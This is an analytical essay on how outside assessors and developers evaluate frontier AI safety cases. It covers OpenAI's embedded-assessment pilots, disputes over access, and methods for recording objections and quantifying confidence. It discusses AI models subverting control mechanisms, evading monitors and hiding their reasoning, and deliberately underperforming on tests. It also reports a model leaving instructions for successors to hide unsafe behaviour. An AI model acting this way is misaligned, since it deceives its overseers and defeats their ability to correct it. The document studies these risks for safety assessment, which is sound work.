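A false attestation makes the review almost worthless, even though every fact in it is still correct. A little doubt about the attestation weakens the review much less. The calculation assumes that the attestation is no more likely to be false when the model is deliberately underperforming. This may be too optimistic, since training that teaches a model to hide its reasoning might also teach it to hide its abilities.

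METR had some protection against this. Its review caught many cases of cheating, so GPT-5's reasoning did not leave out everything unwelcome. This evidence does not depend on OpenAI's word, but a model's reasoning could reveal cheating and still omit something else.

Attestations also go out of date, because a true answer about one model may be false for the next. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied updated answers to key claims from a questionnaire that METR had written for an earlier pilot. OpenAI also shared the model's raw reasoning, so METR could look for evidence against the answers.

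### OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements that make attestation a formal part of outside assessment. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes pilots with four assessors, who work inside the company, and sets out protocols for scope, disputes, conversations with employees, attestation, conflicts of interest and publication.

The agreement with Apollo has the most detailed public terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes at length, turns this into four claims that Apollo will assess in two stages:

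1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo's post presents the same four points as open questions, such as whether training incentivises subversion. OpenAI's wording is closer to that of a safety case, in which the developer asserts a claim and the assessor looks for reasons to doubt it.

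For the first stage, OpenAI promises access to selected public and unreleased models and to checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Apollo will also get relevant training data and test results, records of changes to the training, the monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged, and conversations with researchers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, also lists relevant code and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning. All of this access is limited to the agreed claims and to specific models and periods.

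The table shows how Apollo could use this material, and what would remain unverified even if every result were reassuring.

| Claim | Likely evidence | What would remain unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Rewards, training data and code, and tests of successive checkpoints | Whether other training runs did |
| Strong tests do not elicit it | Apollo's own tests, along with OpenAI's results | Whether a stronger test would, and whether the models knew that they were in a test |
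| No attempts in internal use | Monitoring records and flagged behaviour | Anything that the monitors missed or did not cover |
| The reasoning would be detectable | Tests of whether monitors flag reasoning that Apollo knows to be subversive | Subversion that the model can carry out without revealing reasoning |

Claim 4 is effectively a side-claim for claims 2 and 3. If the monitors cannot detect subversive reasoning, clean monitoring records are weak evidence that no model attempted subversion. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims. If the training report comes out first, readers may have to judge conclusions that draw on the models' reasoning before they know whether that reasoning reliably reveals subversion.

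There is already some evidence against the claims in their broadest form. UA.News mentions that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and an agent can get out of control without trying to subvert its developer's safeguards. Still, whether Apollo finds claim 3 true or false could depend on the models, periods and definition of subversion that the parties agree on, so it helps to read those terms before the finding.

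### Redactions and declined attestations

According to UA.News, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. When Apollo publishes a report, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because it dislikes the finding. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo calls this right to discuss the limits of its own work "meta-transparency".

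A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in June. If Apollo can find the gap in the monitoring records, it can report it as its own finding, subject to redaction. Otherwise, it can ask OpenAI to attest that the monitor was off. If OpenAI agrees, readers learn about the gap on OpenAI's word. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it asked for an attestation relevant to claim 3 and did not get one, but the terms do not seem to let it repeat what the engineer said.

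This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, since an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story. It also gives OpenAI a reason to attest to damaging facts, because if it declines, readers may imagine something worse than an idle monitor. That incentive is weak if OpenAI declines often, or for harmless reasons such as not having checked, because readers will stop treating a refusal as a bad sign.

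A safety case makes a refusal simpler to handle because the developer has the burden of proof. If the developer declines to give an attestation, any slot that depends on it is empty, whatever the reason for declining. Readers only need Apollo to name the claim that the missing statement would have supported, and don't have to guess whether OpenAI was hiding something.

In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which is that developers should have time to fix problems before a report appears (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a flaw that an attacker could exploit. But if the developer releases the model while still fixing the flaw, the report comes too late to inform the release decision.

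### The other three assessors

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, read the model's attempts at training tasks and study the monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the assessment is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

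*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). This is the arrangement closest to reviewing a safety case, because it concerns whether test results support the conclusions OpenAI draws from them. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The parties hope to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results influence release decisions.

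Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

### The dispute over access

Anthropic had pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many researchers think the November agreements break this promise.

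Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx values such conversations because employees can tell assessors what the assessors are missing.

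Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds that in many cases the company also approves each member of the assessment team. The newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the pilots and considers the assessors credible, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. In the cyber template, this means nobody outside the company would check slots such as E2.3, which covers the procedure for taking a dangerous model offline.

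Some of the sharpest criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Mikita Balesni recalls watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. The three may judge OpenAI harshly because it fired them, but they also knew the negotiations from the inside. According to thezvi, they were ostensibly fired for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Fair or not, the firings may make approved employees more careful about what they tell Apollo.

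OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, says assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing important safety claims. AI companies also worry that evaluators might take secrets to competitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

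Ahmad's answer is reasonable for claims about data. To check how a training run rewarded a model, an assessor needs the records of that run and someone who can explain them, and reading everyone's Slack messages would add little. His answer is much less convincing for claims about completeness. An assessor who doubts that OpenAI has identified every important way its models might misbehave cannot know in advance which document will reveal an omission. The useful clue may be an offhand remark from an engineer nobody thought to list. Narrow access can therefore support several leaf claims but leave the side-claims that join them without independent evidence.

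In September, Apollo published its own standard, which was employee-equivalent access. In November it called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access, but by 4 December it seemed less satisfied. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article does not say where he made the remark. If the remark is accurate, Apollo might be able to reach a conclusion about claim 1 for that part of the training, but little about internal use. Researchers at Nightingale expect that Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result.

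OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. The accord calls for independent assessments of safety controls, which the pilots plausibly provide. Altman's promise was more demanding, and OpenAI's announcement did not mention it.

### Who pays, and what else assessors depend on

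OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or provide more evidence for them, and to protect against blind spots. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays assessors with money or subsidised computing power and never makes payment depend on whether the results are positive. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but assessors who hope for further work still have a reason to avoid offending it.

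METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. METR still needs this access for much of its work. Relying on voluntary access takes away some of an assessor's independence, because a company that disliked one report could decline to take part in the next. METR also evaluates some models without the developer's involvement, as it did in 2025 with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, but it then has to work without the internal records and attestations that a developer could supply.

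Developers also have some control over what assessors publish. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it. A communications team has interests beyond protecting secrets, so the notice is useful to readers even if the team changed nothing. Apollo's right to describe the effect of redactions improves on this arrangement and on a pilot last summer in which METR and Redwood Research could not disclose redactions independently.

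Goodfire is the least independent of the four. Its work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Even so, a reader filling a template slot with Goodfire's findings could reasonably treat them as OpenAI's own results, produced with expert help.

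OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", a term that usually means a delay before someone can move between an assessor and the company it assesses. Such rules deal with individuals, so they would not affect an assessor that depends on a developer for most of its income.

Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators more access than OpenAI's assessors have, but its first choice was Accenture, a business partner that it will pay. Anthropic also works with specialists who take no fee. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, done in partnership with Anthropic in September. That evaluation covered one model's capabilities, whereas the pledge of employee-level access concerns how the whole company manages risk. If Accenture gets that access, its staff could see much that Apollo cannot,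 including how Anthropic's employees discuss problems among themselves. Readers would then have to consider how willing Accenture is to publish findings that could end its partnership with Anthropic.

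## Writing objections into the case

Accurate evidence can still mislead if the developer looked only for results that supported its conclusion. The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and once they have written that it is safe, they tend to notice evidence for the claim and overlook evidence against it. To counter this confirmation bias, safety researchers have developed ways of writing objections into the case, next to the claims they challenge.

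### Leveson's criticism and the replies to it

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses the term "safety case" only for an argument that a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises Leveson's criticism that such arguments encourage people to gather support for a conclusion they have already reached, especially if they start writing when the system is finished. By then the developer is under pressure to show that the system is safe, and the argument can no longer influence the design. In theory, the reader presumes that the system is unsafe, but nothing forces the writer to do so.

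Leveson prefers prescriptive rules, which tell a company what to do. In a 2014 mailing-list post with the subject line *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson argues that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the company follows it rather than choosing what to show the regulator. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated offshore oil and gas in Britain after the Piper Alpha disaster, had already answered part of this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He points out that prescriptive rules also rest on an unproved claim that anyone who follows them will be safe. He also found no source for Leveson's statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates.

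Wilkinson accepts the point about confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also find it credible, though they reject some of the other criticisms. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, saying researchers have shown that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. The criticism also appears in discussions of AI. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and wants developers to focus on collecting evidence.

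Wilkinson's remedy is a strong regulator that rigorously challenges every case. This is harder to arrange for frontier AI because regulators know much less than developers do, so more of the challenge has to come from the people writing the case and any outside assessors they let in.

### What went wrong with the Nimrod safety case

Both sides of this debate cite the loss of a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Leaking or overflowing fuel met a hot pipe, the aircraft caught fire, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, and the executive summary of his 2009 report, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

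The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Most of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. AI developers risk a similar mistake when they argue that a new model is safe because people used earlier versions without incident.

BAE Systems marked 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe, number H73, carried both labels. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left with these labels. The project team then rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

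In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that the engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft had no part in writing the case, and that few knew it existed. He lists twelve common faults of military safety cases. One is that they are "self-fulfilling prophesies", because their writers argue that a platform is safe and never examine what might make it unsafe. Another is that auditors check the process and not the substance.

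The Nimrod records already listed the danger, H73, and correctly marked it as unresolved. Somebody later changed its status without a good reason, and the adviser who should have objected had not read the reports. So a developer that writes objections into its safety case also needs rules about who may close them and on what grounds.

Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable but wanted to rename them "risk cases", to remind people that they are about managing risk rather than assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence later reviewed and rejected risk cases. They also criticise a proposal by Clymer and colleagues to review a risk case alongside each AI safety case, because Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases. However, the rejection of the name does not show that a second, opposing argument would be useless.

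### Objections to claims, evidence and inferences

An objection can attack an argument in three places. Suppose a developer argues that its model is worse at hacking than a trained beginner, because the model scored lower on a set of test problems.

- An objection to the claim gives a reason to think that the claim is false. For example, after release, a user might publish a recording of the model breaking into a system that beginners cannot break into.
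- An objection to the evidence gives a reason to distrust the result. The testing logs might show that the model's web browser failed in half of the runs.
- An objection to the inference accepts the result but denies that it supports the claim. The test problems might be nothing like real systems.

Bloomfield and colleagues call the first kind a rebutting defeater, and use "undercutting" for defeaters that only give a reason to doubt the claim. Hawkins uses "undercutting" more narrowly, for attacks on the connection between the support and the conclusion. Writers also disagree about what counts as a defeater. *SmartGSN* (2024), which describes a software tool for managing such arguments, quotes a definition that covers any gap in knowledge that prevents perfect confidence. Every safety case has defeaters under that definition, so a long list of them proves little.

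The distinction determines how the developer must respond. If a rebuttal is correct, the claim is false, and the developer must change the system or withdraw the claim. A claim may still be true after a correct undercutting objection, so the developer can look for better support. Most objections to frontier AI safety cases are undercutting, since outsiders can find weaknesses in a test more easily than they can show that a model is dangerous.

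Those who follow Rushby insist on deductive steps, so an assessor who objects to an inference does so by denying a side-claim, in this case that the test problems resemble real systems. Hawkins treats most safety arguments as inductive, meaning their support is never conclusive, and expects every step to have exceptions. The assessor raises the same doubt under either view but attaches it to a different part of the diagram.

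### Methods for recording objections

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed eliminative argumentation, in which the writers of a safety case start by listing reasons why a claim might be false. As Hawkins describes it, they gain confidence by identifying and dealing with these doubts. A tenth successful test adds little if it addresses the same doubt as the previous nine. The weakness of this approach is that the writers may gain confidence by eliminating the doubts they listed while missing a more important one.

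Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has a dialectic extension for recording challenges to an argument. In Hawkins' diagrams, a dotted arrow runs from a challenge to the element it challenges. A cross over a challenge means the developer has shown it to be invalid. Challenges can themselves be challenged, so the diagram can record a whole exchange.

In Hawkins's method, the writers look for significant challenges each time they break a claim into smaller ones, and decide how to deal with them before going further. He lists five responses: rebut the challenge, change the system or the argument, add an argument for confidence in the disputed element, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or monitor for signs that the challenge is right.

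His worked example is an insulin pump. One challenge is that the patient might modify the pump, which the developer rebuts with tests showing it is tamper-proof. Another is that people might not use it as the guide describes, so the operators must supply training records and audits. A third is that the list of hazards might be incomplete. The developer responds by arguing that qualified people compiled the list carefully, and by setting up a way for users to report new hazards.

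Experience with earlier pumps then shows that the list omits a hazard, an allergic reaction to the materials. Hawkins says the developer rebuts this evidence by adding the hazard to the list. Calling this a rebuttal is generous to the developer, because the evidence correctly showed that the list was incomplete. In Hawkins's own terms the response is a change, and the record should show it as one. A reader who sees that the first list left out a known hazard will reasonably wonder what else is missing.

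Some of the responses in the pump example transfer badly to AI. A developer that publishes its model for download cannot claim that the model is tamper-proof. An argument that qualified people followed a careful process is also weaker in a field that has had only a few years to learn which hazards to look for.

In their Assurance 2.0 method, Bloomfield and Rushby call for an active search for defeaters, using counterclaims and countercases. A counterclaim denies a claim in the case, and a countercase is an argument for the denial. This makes some use of confirmation bias, because whoever writes the countercase has a reason to look for evidence that the original writers would rather not find. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), users of the method judge confidence from three perspectives: positive, negative and residual doubts.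 Roughly, these concern how well the evidence supports the case, how well the case survives attack, and what remains uncertain afterwards.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method's categories of residual doubt to frontier AI. Deductiveness doubt concerns the logic of the argument, evidential doubt concerns the quality of the evidence, and interior doubt concerns a step that is logically valid but unsound in the setting where people will use the system. Barrett and colleagues add contextual doubt, which concerns outside conditions that the developer cannot control. In a cyber case, doubt about a baseline from only ten people would be evidential, and more testing could reduce it. Doubt about what new attack tools might appear after release would be contextual, and the developer could manage it only by watching for them.

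A developer can combine these ideas into three statuses for its own objections:

| Status | Meaning | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | The developer has given a reason or new evidence that removes the objection | Rely on the claim |
| Residual | The parties understand the doubt but cannot remove it, and a named person has accepted it | Rely on the claim, with the doubt stated beside it |
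| Open | Nobody has answered the objection or accepted the remaining doubt | Not rely on the claim |

Crosses in a GSN diagram only separate answered challenges from the rest, so the developer would need a written note to show which of the rest are residual doubts and which are still open. The difference matters because a team can accept an open doubt as residual without the evidence to justify it. The Nimrod project team in effect did this when it moved hazard H73 from open to "Tolerable".

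### Did the model underperform on purpose?

The three statuses can be tried on the cyber template's claim C8.2, that a model did not deliberately underperform in tests. Goemans and colleagues support this claim with evidence from fine-tuning (E8.3), since a model would struggle to hide an ability during such training. They name two defeaters but leave the answers to whoever writes a full case.

D8.2 is that fine-tuning might fail to bring out an ability the model has. The training might never settle on a good solution, or it might not carry over to new problems. The examples might also suit the model badly. In that case the model cannot learn to solve the problems as the examples do, although it could solve them by a method that the evaluators never thought of. D8.3 is that a model whose abilities had suddenly jumped might be able to resist the fine-tuning. (The paper also gives the label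 D8.2 to its worry about nation states' better training examples, so anyone who cites it should say which is meant.)

Both defeaters undercut the claim, because neither is evidence that a model held back. The exchange below is invented, like the earlier example it continues. In that example, a model solved 17 of 50 tasks, fine-tuning had added only one, and apprentices averaged 27.

| Stage | Training stopped too early (D8.2) | The model has its own method (D8.2) | A sudden jump in ability (D8.3) |
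|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor's objection | The score might have kept rising | All the examples use one style of attack, so the model may have learned nothing useful from them | The model may be able to resist fine-tuning |
| Developer's answer | Logs show no improvement on practice tasks in the last third of the training | A further round rewarded any correct answer, however the model reached it. The score rose to 18 | Three smaller models in the same family scored 8, 12 and 15, so there was no jump |
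| Counter-objection | None | The model could avoid trying its best method, so that training never rewards it | A model that hid its ability would hide the jump as well |
| Developer's second answer | Not needed | The same training restored a copy that the developer had taught to fail, from 5 tasks to 16 | None so far |
| Final status | Answered | Residual | Open |

The objection about the model's own method is the hardest to answer. Fine-tuning on examples does not depend on what the model chooses to try, but it needs suitable examples. Rewarding correct answers needs no examples, but it works only if the model tries something that succeeds. Each kind of training covers the other's main weakness, so a model would have to overcome both.

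The test with the copy is better evidence than another score, because it shows that the training can restore at least one kind of hidden ability. But the copy failed because the developer had taught it to, and a model that deliberately underperformed without being taught to might do so more thoroughly. The developer also knew in advance that the copy could solve 17 tasks, and nobody knows whether the same training would bring out an ability the developer had never seen.

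The assessor and the developer might reasonably stop here and call the doubt residual. The claim about the score (C7.1) would be wrong only if the model were hiding the ability to solve at least ten more tasks, which would raise its score from 18 to above the apprentices' average of 27. If the model had scored 26, hiding two tasks would be enough, and the person responsible should be slower to accept the same doubt.

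The objection about a sudden jump stays open because the developer's answer relies on scores from the same tests that the assessor distrusts. Goemans and colleagues suggest a partly independent check: tracking how a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, changes with its size or the computing power used. It would probably be harder for a model to disguise its general skill at prediction than its score on 50 hacking tasks. The check is imperfect because overall loss can fall smoothly while one skill improves abruptly.

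The developer cannot rely on C8.2 until it supplies this or something better, even though two of the three objections are closed. C7.x, the claim that the evaluators drew out everything the model can do, depends on C8.2, so it also lacks support. If the developer reported only that it had dealt with two of the three objections, it would hide this from readers and could lead them to infer that C8.2 was nearly established.

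A countercase might produce evidence missing from this exchange. Someone who had to argue that the model did hold back could run the same tasks twice, presenting them once as a test of dangerous abilities and once as routine debugging work. A much higher score on the second run would count against C8.2. Equal scores would be mildly reassuring, though the model might recognise that the second run was also a test. The developer's team could run this comparison too, but has little reason to think of it while trying to support C8.2.

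### Objections from language models

Finding good objections takes expertise and imagination, and it has to be done again whenever the system changes. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, propose using language models for part of this work. They tried this on two systems and report that the models efficiently found both defeaters that analysts already knew about and feasible ones that nobody had foreseen. They present the results as initial and intend the models to help safety analysts, not replace them.

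*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) tests a similar approach on cases written in eliminative argumentation notation. The paper's motivation is that earlier methods for finding defeaters miss some kinds of weakness. It considers only uncertainty about the argument, not other kinds such as uncertainty from chance events.

Recovering known defeaters is a useful check that the method can find what experts found, but it is weaker evidence if the model read about those defeaters in training. Unforeseen defeaters are more valuable, but someone has to judge whether each one is realistic and whether it would matter if true. This may take as much time as the model saved. To find out, researchers would need to count how many suggestions experts rejected and how many important defeaters the model missed.

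Both papers used models from 2024 or earlier, and current models would probably suggest better objections. But a more capable model may itself be the subject of the safety case, a problem that does not arise with aircraft or insulin pumps. A developer that asks a model for reasons to doubt that model's honesty is relying on the honesty it is trying to establish. The developer can check any serious objection on its merits, but learns very little if the model suggests none. A model from another company would be a better source of objections, although similar training might cause both models to miss the same problems.

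### When to stop

Language models also make it easy to produce thousands of objections, and even without them the exchange could go on indefinitely, because every answer rests on further claims that someone can dispute. An assessor who opposed a release could keep raising objections until the developer gave up, while a developer could hide a serious objection among hundreds of trivial ones. Haddon-Cave saw something like this second problem in military safety cases, whose writers gave minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. He also saw GSN diagrams that were yards long, and warned of "false comfort in complexity".

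A strict rule would be to stop looking for objections only when the case is indefeasible, meaning that no new information could change the conclusion. A safety engineer would like to achieve this, but no frontier AI developer could meet the rule if it were taken literally, because researchers keep finding new things that these models can do.

Hawkins offers a more practical rule, that writers should be proportionate and pursue only challenges that could threaten the case. He accepts that they will sometimes find no significant challenges, but he thinks the search is still worthwhile. To keep the diagram readable, he would store resolved exchanges in a separate view where readers can see why the argument took its present form.

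His rule leaves open who decides which challenges are significant. He wants the writers to look for challenges at every step, while objections can still affect the design, with independent review later. But writers who are prone to confirmation bias will also be inclined to think the objections they cannot answer are unimportant. One of the traps Haddon-Cave takes from the safety researcher Tim Kelly is a shortage of people skilled at challenging a case rather than writing one.

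The parties could agree on a rule before they know which objections will arise:

- An objection enters the case if it names a claim, gives a reason to doubt it, and could change the decision if it turned out to be right. The person who raises it does not need proof.
- The developer may propose that an objection is answered, but someone who did not write the case has to agree.
- Nobody can reopen an answered objection without a new reason or new evidence.
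- If the deadline for a decision arrives first, every unanswered objection stays open, and the developer cannot rely on the claims it affects.

The last condition gives the developer a reason to answer objections promptly, since an unanswered objection stays open however long the developer delays. Requiring that an objection could change the decision protects the developer from an assessor who wants to argue indefinitely. However, someone must then judge how much each objection matters, which Goemans and colleagues list as a subject for further research. Two honest people may disagree about an objection's importance as much as they disagree about the objection itself.

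## Measuring how far apart the parties are

Two people who disagree about how much an objection matters can each put a number on their confidence in the claim it challenges. The numbers will be rough, but comparing them claim by claim can show where most of the disagreement lies and which test would do most to reduce it.

Confidence here means the probability someone assigns to a claim being true, not the risk the claim describes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares it to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun and such forecasts are wrong one time in 20, the forecast is "sunny" and the confidence in it is 95%. Similarly, a developer could be 95% confident that a model's cyber risk is acceptable without claiming a 5% chance of a cyberattack.

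Barrett and colleagues tried to put such numbers on the cyber template by following Assurance 2.0, which assigns a probability to each leaf claim and combines them into a figure for the top claim. Some leaf claims need hardly any judgement. A claim that only reports the model's test score has a probability close to 1 once the result has been checked. Others are forecasts, such as the claim that a company's executives would take a profitable model offline within a day of learning that it was dangerous.

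### Asking experts, or language models, for probabilities

The Delphi method collects forecasts from a group of experts without letting the most senior or talkative members dominate. A coordinator sends everyone the same question, and the experts answer separately. The coordinator then sends round a summary of the estimates and the reasons for them, usually without names. The experts can revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates settle or the coordinator reaches the last planned round.

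Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They assigned the copies 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and regulatory policy analyst, and turned up the model's randomness so the answers would vary. A run ended after five rounds, or sooner if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted towards copies whose estimates changed less between rounds.

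A test of the procedure used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions were posted after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the study. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This is impressive because the humans sometimes had over six months' more information. But the panel also gave fewer extreme probabilities, and a forecaster who always stays near the average frequency can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen.

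The panel then estimated how likely each of the cyber template's eight defeaters was to hold. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, including 71% for the worry that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and 67% for the worry that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. The eighth estimate was 19%, for the possibility that a model schemes to get past fine-tuning. Barrett and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times and found that results varied little, which they count in the procedure's favour.

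Fifty copies of one model can easily agree and still be wrong. The seven high estimates also hardly distinguish one defeater from another, because they are so close together compared with the standard deviation of 4 to 7 points between runs. The model may give about 70% to any worry that sounds reasonable. If the eight estimates were accurate and the defeaters independent, the chance that none held would be about 1 in 3,700. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, because developers are expected to deal with most of these defeaters when they turn the template into a real case.

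A developer and an auditor could measure their disagreement by running a Delphi exercise with people from both sides. The usual aim of such an exercise is consensus, but here they should stop when people no longer change their estimates, and report each side's figures separately. If half the panel is 95% confident in a claim and the other half is 70% confident, the average of 82.5% matches nobody's view and hides the 25-point gap.

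### Two rules for combining confidence

Suppose an argument needs all of its leaf claims, and that someone has confidence p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ in them. If the claims are independent, so that learning about one would not change anyone's confidence in the others, the probability that all of them are true is the product:

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Independence is often unrealistic. One careless team may have chosen the test problems and also run the tests, in which case a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other more likely. A second rule avoids the assumption by adding up the doubts, where the doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. The chance that at least one claim is false can't be greater than the sum of the separate chances, so the probability that all are true is at least:

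1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

If this comes out negative, the lower bound is 0. (The paper says that the bound assumes independence, but it holds however the claims are related.)

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to part of the claim about novel attacks, C2.2. In their version, the developer detects a new kind of attack within one day, revises the safety case within five, and takes the model offline within one more. Each of these three claims has evidence and a side-claim, and another side-claim is that there is no delay between the steps. That makes seven probabilities, ranging from 0.6 to 0.9, which the researchers made up for illustration. The product is 0.17 and the lower bound is 0.

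To be 95% confident in this one fragment, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts under either rule. The paper describes this as extremely difficult to achieve, and a complete safety case has many more parts. It concludes that quantifying confidence is hard but can improve the case. People have to write down the side-claims before they can assign probabilities to them, and may then notice that some have little support.

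### A developer and an auditor compare figures

The following invented example simplifies an argument from the template by Goemans and colleagues. The developer and the auditor have read the same test report, and each states how confident they are in five leaf claims.

| Leaf claim | Developer | Auditor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of risk models is complete (C3.x) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0% |
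| The proxy tasks are adequate (C5.1) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 36% |
| The thresholds are adequate (C5.2) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0% |
| The results are correct (C7.1) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0% |
| The evaluators drew out everything the model can do (C7.x) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 64% |
| All five, if independent | 0.81 | 0.50 | |
| All five, lower bound | 0.79 | 0.39 | |

The last column uses logarithms because they turn the ratio of the developer's product to the auditor's into a sum, with one term for each source of disagreement. Elicitation contributes ln(0.95/0.70) = 0.305, and the proxy tasks contribute ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.172. These are 64% and 36% of the total, 0.477. The lower bounds differ by 0.40, which divides in almost the same way, with 0.25 from elicitation and 0.15 from the proxy tasks.

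The developer and the auditor disagree whatever they assume about independence, because the ranges their figures can fall in don't overlap. The developer's figure must lie between 0.79 and 0.95, and the auditor's between 0.39 and 0.70. The upper limit of each range is the probability of the weakest leaf, since an argument that needs every leaf cannot be more likely to hold than that one.

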